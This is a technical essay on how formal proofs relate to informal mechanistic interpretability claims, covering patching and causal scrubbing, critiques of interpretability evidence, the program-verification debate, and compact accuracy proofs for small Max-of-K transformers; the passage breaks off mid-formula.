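# The role of formal proof in validating informal mechanistic interpretability claims

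## Mechanistic claims and how they are usually tested

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network computes its output by examining the calculation inside it. An ordinary evaluation records a network's answers, whereas a *mechanistic claim* describes the steps that produce them, for instance that one component finds an earlier name in a text and another copies it. Researchers mostly support such claims with experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes several core hypotheses on which this work rests and adds that nobody has yet rigorously proved them. Fewer studies attempt mathematical proofs, and how much those proofs have changed researchers' beliefs varies considerably.

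### A small transformer

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results of the calculation, called *activations*, change with each input. The *transformer* is the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes some very small transformers, including a one-layer model with twelve attention heads that makes a convenient example.

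The model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and predicts the next token. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. This vector is the start of the *residual stream* at that position. Every later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is always the sum of the embedding and all outputs so far. At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into *logits*, one score per token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

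*Attention heads* move information between positions. A head uses one matrix, $W_{QK}$, to weight the positions it reads from and another, $W_{OV}$, to transform what it copies from them. It computes a score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$ for the current position $i$ and each position $j$ up to it, then converts the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then multiplies each vector $x_j$ by $W_{OV}$ and adds the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij}W_{OV}x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

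Elhage and colleagues left out the other main component, the *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron), partly because they had had much less success understanding it. An ordinary transformer has one after each attention layer. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$ separately at each position, where $h$ is the residual stream at that position and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. In the original design, $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes information between positions, while MLP layers often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

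### Testing the claim that a head copies

In the one-layer model, a researcher can test the informal claim "this head copies the token it attends to" using only the weights, by multiplying the matrices along the path from an attended token to the logits. In the product $M = W_UW_{OV}W_E$, the entry $M_{ut}$ is the amount by which full attention to token $t$ raises the logit of token $u$, so a copying head should have large entries on the diagonal. But $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for a person to inspect.

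Elhage and colleagues therefore summarised it by its eigenvalues. If $Mv=\lambda v$ with $\lambda$ positive, then $v$ is a mixture of tokens that raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, whereas ten of the twelve heads had the strongly positive pattern that copying requires, and reading through the largest entries by hand gave the same impression. They warned all the same that this was not "dispositive proof". A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to see why. The matrix

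$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-1&3\\-2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attention to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues considered other definitions, such as a positive diagonal, or a token raising its own logit more than any other token's. They were not sure that any of them fully captured what people mean by copying.

Elhage and colleagues also drew something close to a small deduction from the weights. One matrix governs how well the attended token matches the current one, and another governs how the attended token affects the prediction. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found errors of this type in the weights.

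Larger models have too many interacting parts for this, so researchers turn to interventions. An *ablation* removes or replaces a component's output while the rest of the network runs as usual. If the copying head matters, ablating it should worsen predictions on text with repeated names. The replacement may be zeros, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on another randomly chosen input. Redwood Research's 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing* argues for the random input because zeros and averages put the network into states it does not normally reach, and so test a slightly different network.

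*Activation patching* is more selective. To test the copying head, a researcher could run the model on a text that mentions Ralph and save the head's output. The researcher would then run the model on the same text with Alice in Ralph's place, replacing the head's output with the saved one. If the head copies, the prediction should shift from Alice towards Ralph. What the experiment can find depends on the pair of texts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a run on "The Colosseum is in", where patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that handle the language.

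Patching normal activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether it is necessary. A component can be necessary but not sufficient if the output also needs another component, and sufficient but not necessary if another component can replace it. Such replacement happens in real networks. In a well-studied circuit (a subset of components said to carry out one behaviour) in the language model GPT-2 small, ablating a head that copies names causes a backup head to do the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, making an important head look much less important than it was.

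Causal scrubbing, the method named in the Redwood post's title, makes all the swaps that a hypothesis permits simultaneously. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of computations and matches each one to a component of the network. The researcher then replaces every activation with one from another input, chosen at random from those for which the hypothesis predicts the same value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly detects whether the input is even. When the input is even, the component's activation from any other even input should work equally well. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive activations from any input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that this means intervening on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed circuit.

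Redwood Research tried the method on *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In a two-layer attention-only model, the simple account of these heads recovered 35% of the network's performance. This rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several other pathways. On a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial accounts recovered 88% and 84%, while the full account, which permits more swaps, recovered 72%.

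### Why the evidence is disputed

A high score under causal scrubbing does not establish that a hypothesis is true. The method cannot distinguish between two features (properties of the input that the network represents internally) that always occur together in the dataset. A false account can also score well by omitting a component that harms performance on the inputs tested. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later commented under the post that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and that the negative results had led the group to abandon interpretability. Another commenter replied that the accepted explanation of networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same test. Some researchers accept a weaker standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits that improve on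 earlier ones but are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and validates them by replacing activations with their averages.

Faithfulness scores can change substantially with the type of ablation, so the choice of test affects whether a claim passes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) attributes this finding to Miller and colleagues and therefore measures its selected heads under removal and under patching in two directions.

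A less obvious difficulty arises when experiments change one component at a time. Suppose that patching head B moves a logit by 0.5. A circuit diagram presents this number as a fixed property of B, although nobody has measured it with an upstream head A also changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) works out what such experiments miss. Let $a$ and $b$ summarise the two heads' outputs, and suppose that B normally follows A along a line, $b=ma+c$. Patching A moves the network along this line, and patching B leaves $a$ at its usual value $a_0$. The expression $(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$ is zero in both cases, so adding a multiple of it to an account of the mechanism changes none of the predictions about the experiments. If the candidate accounts are cubic polynomials, they form a 10-dimensional space for two heads, and the experiments cannot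 detect differences along 3 of those dimensions. For five heads, they cannot detect differences along 40 of the 56 dimensions, or 71.4%.

That theorem concerns an idealised connection. In 185 runs on three trained language models, however, Kadu and colleagues never found patching completely insensitive to any cubic account. For one pair of heads in the GPT-2 name-copying circuit, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. They consider this last measurement exploratory.

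Untrained networks raise a different kind of doubt. Many researchers now study activations with *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They address superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Because a dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, a language model writes a description of each, and an automated score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

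Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a public family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance;
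- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices kept;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector at each occurrence of a token.

For the main experiments, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with dictionaries 64 times as large as the activation vector and 32 features active at a time. They drew 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in sample texts were ones on which the feature was active. The researchers measured the model's performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

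In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomised models overlapped, and only the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised curves was wider in the smallest models. The overlap is probably because a random network still gives the same token the same starting vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "trainers" or "papers", and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find that the range of distinct tokens activating a feature grew with depth in trained models but not in randomised ones. They conclude only that the average score cannot show that a feature reflects learned computation, although some features do.

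Méloux and colleagues turn this into a general argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found statistically significant "responses", because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The AI counterpart is BERT, an older language model, with random weights. An uncorrected analysis of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews found components that correlated with the reviewer's sentiment at $p<0.05$, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy.

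A textbook correction would probably remove those correlations, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than those the same analysis finds in a random network. To detect these, they propose running every analysis on randomised copies of the network as well. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, since the smallest attainable p-value is then $1/21$. Better methods might fix each fault in turn, but they argue that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, have been statistical controls introduced case by case. Even when an effect is clearly larger than in random networks, several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well.

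Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, attribute slow progress in mechanistic interpretability to the lack of a universal way to evaluate explanations. One possible criterion is usefulness, which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and had them predict how the model would respond to edited prompts. These agents predicted no better than agents given only the transcript.

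### Proof, worst cases and machine checking

Redwood Research described causal scrubbing as a kind of argument that later arguments can overturn, unlike a mathematical proof. A *formal proof* is a derivation in which every step follows from stated premises or earlier steps by fixed rules. The rules are *sound* if they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If the rules are sound and the premises are true, no later experiment can overturn the conclusion, though one may show that a premise doesn't hold for the network of interest. Fixed rules also allow *machine checking*, in which a program such as Lean, a programming language and proof checker, accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof is valid, regardless of who or what found the proof.

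An *average-case* statement concerns performance over a distribution of inputs, such as the claim that attention to a token raises that token's logit for 95% of the tokens in ordinary text. A *worst-case* statement covers every input in a stated domain, such as the claim that attention to each token in the vocabulary raises that token's logit more than any other logit. Proofs exist for both types. The worst-case version of the copying claim is easy to settle for one head of the small model, because a computer can compare all 2.5 billion entries of $M$, and an exhaustive comparison is a proof.

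Experiments cannot cover every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. If 10,000 random trials produce no failures, they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000 fail, so more than $10^{43}$ prompts could still be exceptions. A proof can cover every prompt because its steps concern the weights and whole groups of prompts at once.

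## What a proof establishes about an informal claim, and what it assumes

A theorem concerns a formal statement, whereas researchers usually want to know whether an informal claim is true of a particular network. To get from one to the other they need an argument with three premises:

- *translation*: the formal statement captures the informal claim;
- *fit*: the theorem's assumptions hold of the network in question;
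- *correctness*: the proof contains no invalid step.

If all three premises are true, so is the informal claim. Machine checking ensures only correctness. The copying head from the one-layer model shows how each premise can fail.

Suppose a researcher translates "this head copies" as "attention to a token raises that token's logit". With a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

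satisfies the formal statement. But the head raises both logits by the same amount, and the network's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the head has no effect on the prediction. The theorem is true and the head does not copy.

A better translation is that attention to each token raises that token's logit more than any other, which the researcher can prove by comparing the entries of $M$. The proof assumes that the head's output reaches the logits unchanged. In a deeper network, a later component might read that output and subtract twice its value from the residual stream. Attention to a token would then make that token less likely even though $M$ was unchanged, so comparing the entries of $M$ would no longer establish the claim.

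An error of correctness might look like this: "The eigenvalues of $M$ add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. All the eigenvalues are positive, so every diagonal entry is positive." The first sentence is true, but together with positive eigenvalues it implies only that the *average* diagonal entry is positive. The matrix in the previous section has eigenvalues 1 and 2 but diagonal entries −1 and 4. Lean would reject the faulty step. It would accept valid proofs in the other two examples, where the mistake lies outside the proof.

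*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) divides the work in the same way. Authors can have AI agents write the machine-checked proofs, but they must check for themselves that the formal statements express what they meant. Whether a toy model's assumptions capture the phenomenon of interest remains an empirical question.

Translating an informal claim into a formal one is especially difficult in mechanistic interpretability because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid this problem by determining whether two models share an interpretation without having to write that interpretation down. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all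 their possible implementations are equivalent.

### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists argued about similar premises decades ago, when some hoped to prove that programs meet their specifications. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that this would fail. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it. Even so, a published proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. They thought nobody would scrutinise a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program this way.

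They also had an objection that does not depend on length. People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, but the program is formal. Somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other, and a proof cannot cover that step.

According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the paper led to a drop in funding for program verification, and students were advised to avoid the field. Leslie Lamport, who replied in a *Letter to the Editor*, thought the paper made excellent observations but offered a false choice between ignoring verification and accepting the most naive version of it.

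De Millo and colleagues were too pessimistic about correctness when they predicted that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a complex real-life program. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) describes a counterexample, the operating-system kernel seL4, whose functions have all been fully verified. The objection about the informal step has held up better, since the seL4 developers still test verified code, partly to confirm that its interface is the one they intended.

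The philosopher James Fetzer attacked the fit premise instead, in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but can learn how a running program behaves only from experience because it is a physical process. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory. Ten computer scientists replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that this was a straw man, since verification researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had promised something very close to one.

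The logician Jon Barwise gave the most useful reply here in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He agreed that theorems are about mathematical models, and he called confusing a model with the thing it represents the "Fallacy of Identification". But the gap between a model and the thing it represents exists wherever people apply mathematics. A theorem about a model corresponds to a fact about the world to the extent that the model is faithful, and the evidence for faithfulness usually comes from successful predictions. Models of computers are more faithful than most. Barwise worried more about programs that correctly carry out the wrong algorithm because their designers failed to anticipate a situation or a user.

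Fetzer's gap is fairly narrow for a trained network. The network's weights are already a list of numbers that one can prove theorems about, and the hardware follows the mathematics apart from rounding errors and occasional faults. Barwise's warning matters much more when a theorem is about a simplified transformer and the claim is about a real one.

### What a theorem can be about

Which premise is weakest depends on what the theorem is about. Some theorems are about *one set of trained weights*, for example that a network answers at least 95% of inputs correctly. For these, the fit premise is nearly automatic because the proof uses the actual weights. The weak premise is translation, since accuracy is about the network's outputs and a mechanistic claim is about what happens inside it. Running the network on every input proves its accuracy without any mechanistic claim. Something else has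 to connect the proof to the mechanism, and one proposal is to measure how short the proof is.

Other theorems cover every network of a given architecture. A theorem that no one-layer transformer can perform some task applies to all trained ones, provided that they satisfy its idealisations, such as exact arithmetic, so the premise most open to doubt is fit. A theorem that some one-layer transformer can perform the task shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not produce those weights, or may produce others that perform the task differently. Using such a theorem to support a claim about what a trained network does is a failure of translation.

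Theorems about the outcome of an idealized training process fit real models least well. To make the mathematics manageable, they may assume infinitely small training steps, infinitely wide layers or data generated by a simple formula, none of which are found in real training runs.

Finally, a theorem can be about *an interpretation method*. Kadu and colleagues, for example, prove a theorem about activation patching. Fit is again the weak premise, because the cases in which a method provably fails may be rare in the networks people study, as Kadu and colleagues' tests on language models suggest.

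In many of these cases, fit depends on the *transfer assumption* that a result about an idealized model or a toy network also holds for another, usually larger, network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, warns that findings from toy models may not apply to large networks. De Millo and colleagues objected to generalizing in a similar way from short algorithms to commercial software. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in production systems consisted of user interfaces and error messages, which have no counterpart in a textbook algorithm. They added that changing a single bit could ruin a program.

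According to Barwise, assumptions that are close to the truth lead to conclusions that are close to the truth if the world is continuous enough. Neural networks satisfy this condition better than ordinary programs do, since a sufficiently small change to the weights changes the logits only slightly. But this continuity doesn't justify extending a theorem about a two-layer network to one with a hundred layers, because the difference between them is not a small change. To support that extension, researchers have to derive a prediction from the theorem and test it in the larger network.

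### Axioms for a valid interpretation

One response to the translation problem is to define what a mechanistic interpretation is. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2024) treats the network and its explanation as two programs with the same number of steps. The network operates on activations, and the explanation operates on human-readable symbols. An *abstraction* function $\alpha_i$ converts the activations after step $i$ into symbols, and a *concretization* function $\gamma_i$ converts symbols back into activations.

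Let $T_i(x)$ be the network's activations after $i$ steps on input $x$. Let $H_i(x)$ be the explanation's symbols after $i$ steps, and $h_i$ its $i$-th step alone. The explanation is $\epsilon$-accurate if it satisfies four axioms at every step, each with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ over the inputs:

1. Prefix equivalence: $\alpha_i(T_i(x))=H_i(x)$. The explanation, run from the beginning, reaches the same symbols as the network.
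2. Component equivalence: $\alpha_i(T_i(x))=h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))$. Each step of the explanation is right when it starts from the network's own previous state.
3. Prefix replaceability: the network gives its usual output when it continues from $\gamma_i(H_i(x))$, so the explanation can replace all the steps so far.
4. Component replaceability: the network gives its usual output when $h_i$ replaces step $i$ alone.

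Axioms 1 and 3 are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the steps together could produce an error on every input. Palumbo and colleagues found that the best-known study of modular addition, by Nanda and colleagues, offered evidence for something like axioms 2 and 4 but none for axioms 1 and 3.

They tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right on 99.76% of the test data. In their explanation, the first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer then test assignments of true and false to the variables. The network predicts "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

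Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the neurons, a simple one and a more complicated one based on decision trees. The simple description was wrong about which neurons were active on about 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the decision trees. But when the researchers replaced the real neurons with each description, the simple one changed the network's final answer on only 0.3% of formulas and the decision trees on 1.3%. (All these figures are upper ends of 95% confidence intervals.) A test of outputs alone would therefore have favoured the simple description, even though it was less accurate about which neurons were active.

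These results are estimates from samples, so they are experimental evidence, not proofs. A proof could still aim to show that the definition is met. The modular-addition network adds two numbers modulo 113, so it has only 12,769 possible inputs, and a computer could check them all.

Even then, the researcher would have to decide when two intermediate states count as the same. Nanda and colleagues explain the network as representing the numbers as sines and cosines and combining them with trigonometric identities. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches when they treated two states of the middle step as equal if they had identical effects on the later steps. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, with the same network and explanation, $\epsilon$ for that step rose from 0.000335 to 1 on axioms 1 and 2. They believe that their axioms are necessary for a valid interpretation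 but may not be sufficient, and they do not address whether a person can understand the interpretation.

### Proof among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that we can falsify an explanatory theory but cannot prove it true. They therefore draw on four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science for *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, consistency, success on new data ("fruitfulness"), the ability to unify separate observations, and appeal to general laws. They give particular weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being *hard to vary*. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases $\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$, where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data given $E$, and $k(E)$ is the complexity of $E$.

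Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising. This method takes an explanation that researchers have already found and uses it to construct a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A high minimum suggests that the explanation is accurate, and a short computation suggests that it is simple. But they rate the method poorly on unification and only moderately on general laws, which is unsurprising because each bound applies to a single set of weights. Theorems about every network with a given architecture are a more natural source of laws, though they give less information about any particular network.

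### How attempted proofs change a claim

A proof can also change a claim by failing. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, illustrates this with Euler's conjecture that every polyhedron with $V$ vertices, $E$ edges and $F$ faces satisfies $V-E+F=2$. To prove it, a teacher in Lakatos's dialogue imagines a hollow rubber polyhedron, removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which leaves $V-E+F=1$ to prove. The teacher then draws diagonals to divide the faces into triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so $V-E+F$ stays the same. It also stays the same as the teacher removes the triangles one by one, until a single triangle remains, with $3-3+1=1$.

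A picture frame refutes the conjecture, because its total is 0. It also shows which step of the proof fails, since a picture frame with one face removed cannot be stretched flat. The teacher keeps the proof and restricts the theorem to polyhedra for which that step works. A pupil then puts a small cube on top of a larger one. This solid meets the new condition, but its total is $16-24+11=3$. The exposed part of the large cube's top is a ring, and a single diagonal does not cut a ring in two. The theorem therefore needs another condition, that a diagonal always divides a face into two pieces.

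The philosopher Gregory Currie states the pattern in logical form. The conjecture $\forall x(Px\to Qx)$ becomes the theorem $\forall x(P'x\to Qx)$, where $P'$ combines the premises used in the proof. Similarly, a researcher trying to prove that a head copies every token might find that the inequality fails for some rare tokens and restrict the claim to the rest. If the added condition instead concerns the network, such as a limit on how much later layers interfere, it may make the theorem true but also make it harder to establish that the theorem fits the network.

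Four questions help to determine whether a proof has changed which claims researchers accept:

- What did they believe before?
- Did the proof change their view of whether the claim was true, the range of cases it covered, or its wording?
- Did later work adopt the change?
- Had an experiment already settled the matter?

Euler had checked his formula on many solids and believed that it held for all solids. Analysis of the proof changed the formula's scope and wording, but later mathematicians adopted the change only in part. In 1960, for example, Hugo Steinhaus wrote that the formula held for any division of the globe into countries. San Marino refutes this because it lies inside Italy and so makes Italy a ring. The nearest thing to an experiment was the discovery of solids such as the stacked cubes, which Simon Lhuilier noticed in 1812–13. These solids were enough to refute the original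 conjecture, and the proof helped to identify the conditions that would repair it.

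## Accuracy bounds derived from a mechanism: the Max-of-K transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether knowledge of a network's mechanism could yield a shorter proof of its accuracy than running it on every input. They chose a task small enough to check exhaustively for comparison. In this task, which they call Max-of-K (here with K = 4), a transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest.

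### The networks and their explanation

Each network has one attention layer with one head, and no MLP layer. Every number has its own token, the residual stream has 32 dimensions, and the prediction comes from the last of the four positions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible ones. The networks' average accuracy over all possible sequences is 99.92%.

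The informal explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues reached it by inspecting the weights of one network, then compared it with summary statistics for all 151 networks.

The evidence about attention comes from the matrix $S$, whose entry $S_{qt}$ is the score that the last token $q$ gives to token $t$, ignoring position. Any matrix is a sum of pieces, each a column multiplied by a row, and its *singular values* are the sizes of those pieces. The largest singular value of $S$ is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so a single piece makes up nearly all of the matrix. In that piece, the column hardly varies with $q$, while the row rises steadily with $t$. The score therefore depends on the size of $t$ and very little on $q$.

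Each increase of 1 in $t$ adds about 1.24 to the score. Because attention weights are proportional to exponentials of the scores, a number receives about $e^{1.236}\approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the number just below it. If one of the four numbers is 40, it gets over 99% of the attention when the others are all 35, but only about 53% when they are all 39.

For copying, the relevant matrix is $M=W_UW_{OV}W_E$, which Elhage and colleagues summarised by its eigenvalues. Here it has few enough entries to compare directly. On average, attention to a number raises that number's own logit by about 22 more than it raises another number's. For every number from about 7 upwards, its own logit gets the largest increase. Smaller numbers are exceptions, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences, so training included few such cases and errors on them barely reduce accuracy.

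The other three parts of the network have small effects: the influence of position on attention, the influence of position on copying, and the *direct path*, by which the last token affects the logits without passing through the head. When Gross and colleagues set the influence of position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### A program, an argument and a trace

The theorems all have the form "this network's accuracy is at least $b$", and each proof has three parts:

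- a program $C$ that takes the weights of any network with this architecture and returns a number;
- an argument $Q$ that, whatever the weights, the number is never greater than the network's true accuracy;
- a trace, which records every step of running $C$ on the actual weights and ends with the result $b$.

Since $Q$ covers all weights, a person needs to write it only once per program. The trace is much longer than $Q$, so Gross and colleagues estimate the length of the whole proof by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that $C$ performs. Length here means the work of checking the proof and excludes the effort of finding the explanation.

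The explanation guides the choice of shortcuts in $C$ but does not appear in the theorem. A program that always returns zero is valid, and so is one whose shortcuts suit a completely different mechanism, but neither gives a useful lower bound on accuracy. If the head attended more to smaller numbers and the network found the maximum in some other way, the programs described below would return correct but very low bounds. A high bound from a program that needs little compute is therefore evidence that the weights have the structure its shortcuts rely on. In this way, a theorem about outputs can support a claim about the mechanism, although it does not rule out a different description of the same structure.

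### From all sequences to pure sequences

The brute-force program runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and takes an estimated $2^{47}$ FLOPs. Each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of cases by 64.

The next program uses the way attention combines tokens. Take the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20. The network answers correctly if 50 has a higher logit than every wrong answer $u$. For each token $t$, let $s_t$ be its attention score and $v_t$ the amount by which attention to $t$ favours $u$ over 50. Let $d$ be the amount by which the direct path favours $u$ over 50. Ignoring position, the total advantage of $u$ is a weighted average of the $v_t$, plus $d$. Multiplying by the sum of the exponentials, which is positive, shows that 50 beats $u$ exactly when

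$$g(12)+g(50)+g(31)+g(20)<0,\qquad\text{where } g(t)=e^{s_t}(v_t+d).$$

The left side is the average of two sums, $g(50)+g(20)+2g(12)$ and $g(50)+g(20)+2g(31)$. These are the sums for the sequences 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20. If the network gets both of these sequences right, both sums are negative, so their average is negative and the network also gets the original sequence right.

Gross and colleagues call the two simpler sequences *pure*. A pure sequence contains at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other number below the maximum. Position has a slight effect in the real networks, so the program assumes the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues prove that the program can cover every order by trying only two arrangements of the tokens.

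The program then counts the sequences it can prove the network gets right. Suppose the maximum is 50, the last number is 20, and 50 appears once among the first three positions. There are $3\times50^2=7{,}500$ such sequences. If the network passes the pure test for 45 of the 50 smaller numbers, the program counts $3\times45^2=6{,}075$ sequences as correct and the rest as wrong. The network may answer many of the rest correctly, which is one reason the bound is lower than the true accuracy.

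This program proves an accuracy of 95.31% on average using about $2^{25}$ FLOPs, which by these estimates is about four million times fewer than brute force needs. The compute it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, hence the name "cubic proof". Gross said in a 2025 interview with Filan on the AXRP podcast, *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the only insight the proof requires is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token.

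The cubic program saves much more compute over brute force on longer sequences. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to another 604 networks, including ones that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With a vocabulary of 64, the cubic program proved average accuracies of 94.1% for 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20, in under two minutes. Sampling suggests that the true accuracy for 20 numbers is about 99.5%. A brute-force proof for 20 numbers would take about $2^{148}$ FLOPs, or $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. Because the cubic program certifies sequences group by group, the groups can be reweighted to get a bound for a different distribution without a new argument, though the bound may be worse.

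### Using the rest of the explanation

To make the proof shorter still, Gross would first limit its computation, for example to an amount that grows no faster than the square of the vocabulary size. He would then look for the division into cases that captured the most variation within that limit. Under a quadratic limit, the program cannot examine every combination of maximum, last number and third number, so it has to consider these quantities two at a time and assume the worst case for the rest.

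This step relies on the claim that larger numbers attract more attention. The program chooses a gap and treats all numbers at least that far below the maximum as one group. It then assumes that the smaller tokens in a sequence draw as much attention as the number in the group that draws the most, and that copying them does as much harm as copying the most harmful number in the group, even if no single number does both. If the model would still output the right answer under these assumptions, it does so for every sequence whose smaller tokens all come from the group. The program counts a sequence as an error if it contains a number below the maximum by less than the gap.

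Gross and colleagues call this a *pessimal ablation* because it replaces a component's output with the most harmful value that the bounds allow. If the network still answers correctly on a set of inputs, the component's exact behaviour cannot change its answers on those inputs.

Taking worst cases separately can make an accuracy bound much weaker. Suppose the margin by which the right answer wins is $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$, and the program can feasibly vary only two of the three variables at once. Let $f$ be 0 when $y=1$ and 10 when $y=2$. Let $g$ lie between 4 and 6 when $y=1$ and between −6 and −4 when $y=2$. The margin is then always at least 4. But $f$ is smallest (0) at $y=1$ and $g$ is smallest (−6) at $y=2$, so minimising them separately combines two different values of $y$ and gives −6. The program would then count a correct answer as a possible error.

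The *mean-plus-difference trick* moves the average of $g$ over $z$, written $\bar g(y)$, into the first term:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)]\ \ge\ \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)]+\min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)].$$

In the example, $\bar g$ is 5 or −5, so the first minimum is 5. The second is −1, so the total is 4, which is exactly right. The inequality holds for any $f$ and $g$, but it helps only when $g$ varies little with $z$. The explanation of the network shows which components vary little, and therefore where to use the trick. In the basic sub-cubic proof, the trick raises the accuracy bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

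Other versions avoid multiplying out some of the matrices. They keep the main piece of the attention matrix $S$, which corresponds to "larger numbers get more attention", and bound everything else as error. A crude bound on this error gives 28.4%. A better one uses the fact that only differences between the entries of a row matter. For a row vector $a$ and a matrix $B$,

$$\max_{i,j}\,\big[(aB)_i-(aB)_j\big]\ \le\ \sum_k |a_k|\,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj}),$$

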